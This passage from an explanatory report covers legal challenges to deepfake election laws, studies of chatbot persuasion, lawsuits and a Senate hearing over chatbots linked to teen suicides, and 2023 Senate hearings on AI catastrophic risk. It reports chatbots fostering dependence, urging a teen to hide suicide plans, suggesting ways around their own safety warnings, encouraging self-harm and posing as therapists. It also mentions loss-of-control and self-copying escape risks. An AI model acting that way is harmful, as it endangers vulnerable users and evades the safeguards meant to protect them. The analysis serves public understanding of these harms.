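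Mendez also found that the disclaimer required for satire was compelled speech. At the required size, it would often have filled the whole screen, and he wrote that it would "kill the joke." He found the law too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, giving the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might lose the candidate some votes and win others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was "likely" to do harm. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position. Mendez also ruled that the law violated California's constitution, and he found no part of it worth saving. His injunction, however, protects only the plaintiffs.

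Because of Kohls's label, Minnesota's law did not cover his videos, so he could not challenge it. The label did not exempt them in California, where Mendez found that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing and that the law would apply to it unless it carried the state's own disclaimer.

California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs on Assembly Bill 2655 by March 2026. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December. In January 2026, federal judge Shanlyn Park struck down a similar law in Hawaii. Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win over Hawaii government's 'war against political memes'* quotes her objection that officials enforcing it would judge the risk of harm by their own "value judgments and biases."

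### Exposure, persuasion and election results

Politicians often warn that AI misinformation will "influence elections." This can mean that people see a fake, that a fake changes what they think, or that it changes who wins.

Suppose two million people vote in a state, the winner leads by 20,000, and a deepfake of the winner reached one million of those voters. To reverse the result, the deepfake would have to make 10,001 of them switch to the other candidate, or slightly more than one viewer in a hundred. That is possible in a close race, but a million views wouldn't show that it happened. The New Hampshire robocall is good evidence of an attempt to keep people from voting, but Biden still won that primary easily.

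The best evidence about persuasion comes from experiments with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and many then discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The discussions covered 707 political issues.

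In a typical set-up, the conversation moved people about 9 points compared with a control group. The version researchers optimized most heavily moved them about 16 points, and about 26 if they had disagreed at the start. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, but supplying many factual claims worked. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and nearly a third of the claims in the most persuasive version were inaccurate.

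Hause Lin and colleagues published a second set of experiments in *Nature* the same month, this time using real candidates. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, around 10 points.

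These effects are large for political persuasion, but they don't measure changes in vote share. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump. The participants also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes, which most voters will not do. In a real campaign, the other side could use the same technology. A chatbot that argues for a candidate in its own words is also not a deepfake under either state's law. The strongest experimental evidence that AI can change political opinions therefore does little to support a ban on deepfakes.

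Evidence from actual propaganda campaigns is mostly about exposure. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, whose articles about the US-Iran war and related subjects appeared in small and medium outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. The operators also produced batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little sign of engagement with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

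The Russian operation went further by running a fake think tank in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. By their own account, its operators also posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country (WXXI News, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

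OpenAI rated this campaign 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it has given. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that the rating reflects evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly. It doesn't mean that voters changed their minds. Some of the evidence is also weak, because OpenAI relied partly on reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT for their superiors, and the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for. A court would be suspicious of such reports as proof of the campaign's success. But OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, so its findings may understate the total.

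AI generated only a minority of the Russian material. The operators had arranged the school event by deception, but the event was real, so a deepfake law would not have covered it.

### Harm to trust

People who worry about deepfakes can fairly reply that counting switched votes misses much of the damage. Voters who know that any recording might be fake may stop believing real ones, and a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is AI-generated. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend." It can arise even if no individual fake persuades anyone, so the fact that no election was clearly decided by a deepfake is weak evidence that deepfakes are harmless.

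Researchers could study this harm across a population, as they do with pollution. For instance, they could show deepfakes to randomly chosen people and measure how much those people trust genuine news afterwards. National surveys would be less useful because trust in elections falls for many other reasons, including what politicians say about elections without using AI.

A court can accept such evidence, as Mendez did when he found that deceptive content about voting could undermine confidence in elections. But if the damage comes from thousands of fakes together, the share that any one of them contributes may be too small to measure, and it is hard for a state to justify punishing one satirist for it. Assembly Bill 2839 avoided this problem by using a test of whether a particular video was "reasonably likely" to do harm, which Mendez found too vague to apply.

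He suggested that the state fund public education about AI fakes, which would address the general loss of trust without punishing anybody. He also suggested letting only candidates who had been harmed sue, or limiting the ban to lies that cause voter interference or misstate when, where and how to vote. A law against voter interference might have covered the New Hampshire robocall but not the Harris parody. But narrower laws can also conflict with the First Amendment. Cox (2026) reports in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* that in August an appeals court ruled against Minnesota over a separate effort to restrict election disinformation.

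## Emotional dependence on chatbots: the 2025 Senate hearing and the families' lawsuits

A deepfake may slightly reduce the trust of each of a million voters, whereas families who blame chatbots for a death or a breakdown can name the person harmed and often have a transcript of what that person read. Stuart Russell mentioned emotional attachment to chatbots only briefly to the Musk jury, but a Senate subcommittee had devoted a hearing to it in September 2025. Three parents, all of whom were suing AI companies, spoke about their children, followed by two specialists.

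### What the parents reported

The hearing took place on September 16, 2025, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee always puts its witnesses under oath, according to its official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Hawley had asked executives from Meta and other companies to appear, but they declined, as Lima-Strong (2025) notes in *Transcript*. Nobody at the hearing disputed the parents' accounts.

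Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In his written statement for *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told senators that Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and within months was confiding in it. His parents found the conversations only when they searched his phone after his death. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that it knew him better than his brother did. It also urged him to keep his plans hidden when he wanted his family to notice them.

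Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Garcia said that its chatbots had drawn him into sexual role play and that some had posed as licensed psychotherapists. Her lawyers had seen his last messages but she had not, and the company, Character Technologies, claimed that they were trade secrets.

The third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, has a teenage son with autism who also used Character.AI. Within months, she said, he was having daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. He was living in a treatment center when she testified. She had found messages on his phone that encouraged self-harm and called killing his parents an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Character Technologies pushed her lawsuit into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces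 a court, under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

As fact witnesses, the parents could describe how their children changed and what they found on the phones. Raine went further, telling senators that ChatGPT "ultimately took his life." A trial judge would probably leave that conclusion about cause to an expert. He also cited press reports that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week. In court, his lawyers would have to prove that with OpenAI's records or testimony from its employees. In his statement, Raine presented it as fact that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's messages internally, but in his later written answers, *Questions for the Record*, he said only that the family believed this.

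### Survey figures, product tests and psychology

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for parents, reported in his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Torney, 2025), that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion when someone uses it for emotional support, so the 72 percent is not the share of teenagers in romantic relationships with chatbots.

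He also told senators that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. According to the footnotes to his statement, the two figures come from different surveys. The 37 percent comes from an older survey about generative AI in general, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

For the product tests, Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental health lab set up accounts that looked like teenagers' and raised subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Even when messages clearly referred to suicide or self-harm, Meta AI gave appropriate crisis help in only about one in five conversations. Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged a tester who described symptoms of psychosis. The *Washington Post* confirmed many of the Meta results.

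These tests are good evidence of faults in the products because other people can repeat them. But Torney's statement does not give the number of conversations behind "one in five," and the testers were playing a part. The tests cannot show how often real teenagers have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards. Independent testing also has legal risks. Torney wrote in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025) that platforms' terms of service leave researchers unsure what they may do.

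Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, explained why teenagers might be especially vulnerable. The brain regions that respond to attention and praise mature quickly at puberty, while the region that restrains impulses does not mature until the mid-twenties. A chatbot that nearly always agrees supplies praise without the arguments and misunderstandings of a friendship. Prinstein feared a cycle in which a teenager who finds people difficult retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice with people, and finds them even more difficult.

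Decades of research support the account of adolescent development in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025). Prinstein's evidence about chatbots is much more limited, and he acknowledged in a footnote that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data. For the link between AI companionship and loneliness, he cited an unpublished manuscript about young adults. That study collected data at only one point in time, so it could not show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. He had seen no data on how many people use chatbots as therapists and relied on what college students told him.

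Prinstein sounded more certain in his spoken testimony than in his written statement. He told senators that science "reveals" that many young people trust AI more than their parents or teachers, but in the written statement he attributed this to "emerging research." The two works he cited there are a study of social media and mental health and a set of recommendations about early childhood.

Both specialists wanted mandatory safety testing. Torney also asked for age checks, limits on companion features for under-18s, and laws making companies liable when their systems harm children. Prinstein wanted Congress to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to make companies keep reminding users that they are talking to AI. He told senators they need not wait for long-term studies before acting, but also wanted them to fund such studies. In his written answers, *Questions for the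 Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) said the most powerful research would link records of people's chatbot use, with their consent, to their later health.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Some of her claims relied on strict product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was not careless. This law developed around physical goods. A publisher, for example, might be strictly liable for a book with a toxic binding but not for the ideas in it.

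Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and its conversations were ideas. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the motion in which the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction will be hard to apply, because a chatbot designed to flatter users harms them through what it writes.

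Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found that the app was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The first account is closer to her wording. But she ruled only on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had tested the evidence, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

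Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she left the question open. If another court rules that it is speech, families may face some of the same objections that defeated California's deepfake law.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

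### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court on August 26, 2025. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), lists seven claims. Four allege defective design or failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are an unfair business practices claim, a wrongful death claim for the family's own loss, and a "survival" action for claims Adam could have brought himself.

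Under one California test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this idea, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post. Under another test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and showing that a safer design was available helps the plaintiff's case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's argument that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have blocked conversations about self-harm in the same way.

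OpenAI denies liability. It attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI also said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Like Character Technologies, OpenAI describes its chatbot as a service.

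Adam's father had already said in his answers to senators that the warnings often failed to appear, that they never ended a conversation, and that ChatGPT itself had suggested a way around them. If that is right, the misuse defense looks weak. California law generally excuses a manufacturer only when the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee, though a jury can reduce damages if the user was partly at fault. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a distressed teenager asking a chatbot about suicide.

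On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven other lawsuits about ChatGPT and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, perhaps because they did not want to wait for newer cases. In July, lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The Raines' case had apparently not reached a jury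 by early December.

Raine had also asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o if the company could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### When the user was already unwell

Even if a jury accepts OpenAI's account of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, the lawsuit can still succeed. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and a death can have several such factors. Defendants are also liable for harm that is worse because the victim was already vulnerable. A careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones has to pay for all the fractures, even if a healthier person would only have been bruised.

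But the driver is not liable for injuries the victim already had. If Adam would have died at about the same time regardless of what ChatGPT wrote, the product did not legally cause his death. The jury would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT more safely. A safer version might have ended the conversation or alerted a parent, which could have mattered because Adam's family did not know he was in danger. OpenAI could reply that a determined teenager would have gone to another website.

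A lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a suicide raises two questions of causation. General causation is whether a chatbot with these features can push vulnerable people toward suicide, and specific causation is whether it did so to the person who died. A psychiatrist could address specific causation by reconstructing the person's last months from medical records, messages and interviews, but would need research on other people to address general causation.

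In older cases, American courts often treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct had caused an uncontrollable impulse or when the defendant was a hospital caring for the person. Many courts now give more weight to whether the death was foreseeable. No court has yet settled how these rules apply to chatbots.

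Whether a chatbot caused a death can also have different answers for two deaths in the same event. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT caused her death is a separate question from whether it caused his.

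One lawsuit concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). If so, OpenAI could not blame an earlier illness. Still, the absence of a known cause is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Raine's family had not noticed anything wrong either.

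### Chat logs as evidence

In most lawsuits over a suicide, a jury has to rely on what friends and relatives remember, but chat logs preserve the exact words and time of each message. The rule against hearsay should not exclude the chatbot's messages, because the family offers them to show what Adam read, not to prove that they were true. Adam's own messages are evidence of his state of mind, and courts have long made exceptions to the hearsay rule for such evidence.

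The order of the messages matters most because it shows whether the user or the chatbot first raised suicide. Even if the user did, the chatbot's replies may still have strengthened the idea. Raine told senators that Adam's conversations became longer and more frequent in his final months. ChatGPT could have been making him worse, or he could have turned to it more as he got worse. The logs are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out everything he said to other people.

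Counting words can also mislead. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam. But a message that gives a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and chatbots usually write more than their users. The 1,275 mentions may include some of the 100 or more referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defense. In a better analysis, trained readers who did not know which side had hired them would sort the messages into encouragement, neutral discussion and attempts to get help.

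Families cannot always get the full logs they need as evidence. The Raines found Adam's on his phone, but Garcia had to sue for her son's and even then could not read all of his messages. If other companies turn to arbitration, as Character Technologies did, much of this evidence may never become public.

### What research has found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on emotional dependence, a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

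The researchers randomized the type of voice and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. So heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without it. The trial also included no one under 18.

A later experiment comes closer to what the lawsuits allege about design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 3,532 people to versions of a model that differed in how strongly they tried to build a relationship with users. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. The researchers found no discernible benefit to mental or social well-being. This is good evidence that a design choice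 can create attachment, but it doesn't show whether attachment leads to self-harm, which nobody could ethically test by experiment.

Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and reported in 2026 that chatbot use had apparently harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening their delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so they may have missed many cases. Some of the delusions attributed to chatbot use may also have worsened without it.

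OpenAI has published the largest numbers. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company gave the same percentage for users who show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

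The two groups may overlap, so they can't be added. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.15 percent.

Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. In US government surveys, more than 1 percent of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. A harmless chatbot with 800 million users would still receive many messages from people in crisis. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or with users of a safer version.

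Raine gave senators a figure with the same weakness, Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. In an interview, Altman had started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, as roughly a tenth of humanity did. The estimate would be 1,500 whether ChatGPT caused suicides, prevented them or made no difference.

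Prevalence can still help the families show that such conversations were foreseeable, because OpenAI estimates that a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week. However, the company published its figures after Adam's death, so his parents would have to show what it knew earlier.

### The laws that followed

Several senators used the hearing to promote bills that would make AI companies easier to sue. In closing remarks quoted by Lima-Strong, Hawley predicted that the companies would not change their behavior until they had to face juries. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described the AI LEAD Act, which he and Hawley introduced later that month. The bill would let people sue in federal court over harm caused by AI systems. It would also classify those systems as products, settling a point that Character Technologies and OpenAI have both contested.

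California acted first on companion chatbots for children. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which Garcia had supported, on October 13, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

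Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Because the law spells out what a chatbot company owes its users, plaintiffs have less to argue about that duty, but they must still show that the violation caused their injury. The protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, and the law doesn't require operators to check.

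On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children's access to companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of them. New York's law on AI companions took effect that November. It also requires reminders and a procedure for handling suicidal messages, but it leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

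Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had also attended the hearing, introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Making adults prove their age raises objections about privacy and free speech. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves or draw them into sexual conversations. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

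## The 2023 Senate hearings and the dispute over distraction

Blumenthal and Hawley began working together on AI two years before the GUARD Act. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Hawley was its senior Republican, and they held a series of hearings on how to regulate AI. At two of these, in May and July, witnesses discussed both present harms and possible catastrophe. During the same months, a public dispute began over whether warnings of extinction distract from people AI is already hurting.

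### Altman's worst fear

Three witnesses testified under oath on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were Sam Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticized the methods behind chatbots. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He listed harms that had already happened, including disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud, and said perhaps the "biggest nightmare" was the displacement of millions of workers. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

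When the questions began, Blumenthal read out a line from 2015 in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

Altman answered as if the 2015 sentence were about unemployment, though it is hard to read that way. He said the effect on jobs was difficult to predict, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature," and that the jobs of the future would be better than today's. Montgomery described IBM's training courses.

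Marcus first gave his own view of jobs, saying that AGI would replace a large fraction of them, perhaps in 50 years. He then returned to the question of Altman's worst fear, saying that he didn't think it was employment and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

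Altman still had not mentioned extinction. A cross-examining lawyer would have asked what he meant by "quite wrong," but Blumenthal thanked him and Hawley moved on to elections. Two weeks later, Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

### Which harms came first in May

Montgomery began with bias, misinformation and harmful content. Marcus began with "persuasive lies" that outsiders would use to affect elections, then described harms to individuals. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a role in a suicide. A third had told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Senators heard about chatbots and suicide more than two years before Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified.

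In his opening statement, Altman mentioned "serious risks" without naming any. When Hawley asked about elections, Altman said that the ability of AI models to manipulate and persuade people was one of his greatest concerns. He came closer to discussing catastrophe when senators asked him what to regulate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild." He later told another senator that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for requiring a license.

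Kennedy's question was unusual. Thirteen senators questioned the witnesses, mostly about topics like elections, privacy, songwriters' rights, local newspapers, children and languages other than English. Late in the hearing, Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks and called that appropriate, though he wanted senators to discuss more capable systems too. Hawley then read out his own list of dangers: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and moved on to another subject. The full title of his office's summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), also mentions election integrity and company liability.

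### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July

The July 25 hearing focused much more on catastrophic risk. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. All three had signed the extinction statement.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when Amodei expected them. Short-term risks were those of current systems, such as bias and misinformation. Medium-term risks, two to three years away, would come from people misusing AI that had become good at science. The long-term risk was that autonomous systems might threaten "humanity as a whole." He wrote that the effect on employment didn't fit any one period.

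Amodei spent most of his time on biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply them. They found that the models of the time could supply some, "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. Senators could do little to check the claim because he only outlined the findings and offered private briefings on the rest.

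In May 2025, shortly before the period Amodei had forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This gives his forecast some support, though Anthropic was judging its own product and did not say that the model supplied every step.

Bengio's main evidence was the speed of progress. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability. They had once thought it was decades or centuries away. He told senators that it could take a few years or a few decades, and that five years would be "really worrisome." *Unleashing the Power of AI* (2023) quotes his testimony that no current advanced system was "demonstrably safe"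 against loss of control.

Russell mentioned bias, disinformation, manipulation and employment in one sentence and said he was happy to discuss any of them. But the research he described in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) was about how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. According to the hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he told senators that the core problem was systems that pursue badly specified goals. He gave the present-day example of social media algorithms, which were trained to maximize clicks and had learned to manipulate users and polarize societies.

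The three men's opening and written statements compare as follows:

| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Bias, privacy, copyright, inaccuracy, misinformation | Discrimination, disinformation | Bias, disinformation, manipulation, effects on employment |
| Catastrophes | Biological attacks; autonomous AI that threatens humanity | Loss of control of superhuman AI; severe misuse | Machines taking control; biological weapons |
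| Time horizon | 2–3 years for biology, longer for autonomous AI | A few years to a few decades for human-level AI | AGI "on the horizon," no date |
| Main remedies | Secure chips and models; mandatory tests before release; money for research on testing | Licenses and audits; much more safety research; work on defenses against rogue AI | A right to know when one is talking to a machine; a ban on algorithms that decide to kill; a kill switch; recalls |

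Bengio also said that, by his calculations, good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100." He gave neither the calculations nor the starting probability, and no senator asked for them. At the Musk trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers later objected when Russell's report repeated numbers of this kind from other people.

### What the senators did with it

Blumenthal told the July witnesses that when he talks to people about AI's benefits, the science-fiction image of a machine out of control "rivets their attention." But his first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake videos of politicians and about scammers who clone a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and musicians. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwan's chip factories and the contractors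 in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. In the second round, Blumenthal turned to superhuman AI, then to emergency shutdown, incident reports and models that anyone can download.

Accounts of the hearing differed in emphasis. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum where many people worry about existential risk, describes the hearing as focused on the subject "a surprising amount"; its author had expected to find only a handful of relevant quotations. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* begins with election security. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) emphasizes large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved abroad. Neither office led with extinction, although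 this hearing had dealt with it at greater length than the others had. Press releases show what senators wanted voters to notice, which may not be what worried them most.

### The open letters and the critics' reply

The dispute over distraction had started in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Marcus all signed. In May, Marcus told Hawley that about 27,000 people had signed and that he had meant it "spiritually, not literally," to call attention to the problems. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and none of the witnesses at that hearing defended a literal six-month halt.

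The second letter was the extinction statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on May 30. It placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Company executives and many academics signed it.

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, published a critical reply on March 31. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team, and Gebru had lost her job there in a dispute over the paper. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including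 worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Their objection was partly about responsibility. They wrote that harm comes from people and companies who decide to deploy automated systems. Talk of powerful digital minds makes it sound as if the machine were to blame. A company that underpays its contractors or uses someone's artwork without permission has made an ordinary business decision, and legislators can regulate that decision without settling whether AI will ever become superhuman.

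Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated the argument in *Scientific American* that August, after the extinction statement. They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and faked pornography as dangers from products already on the market. *Nature* had also complained in a June editorial that talk of doomsday was distracting from present risks.

The claim that the pause letter ignored present harm is a little unfair. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. Marcus, who signed it, spent most of his Senate statement on things chatbots were already doing. *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), the Future of Life Institute's response to the July hearing, mentioned discrimination and disinformation before existential risk. But the letter did not mention the workers who filter training data or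 the people whose work goes into it.

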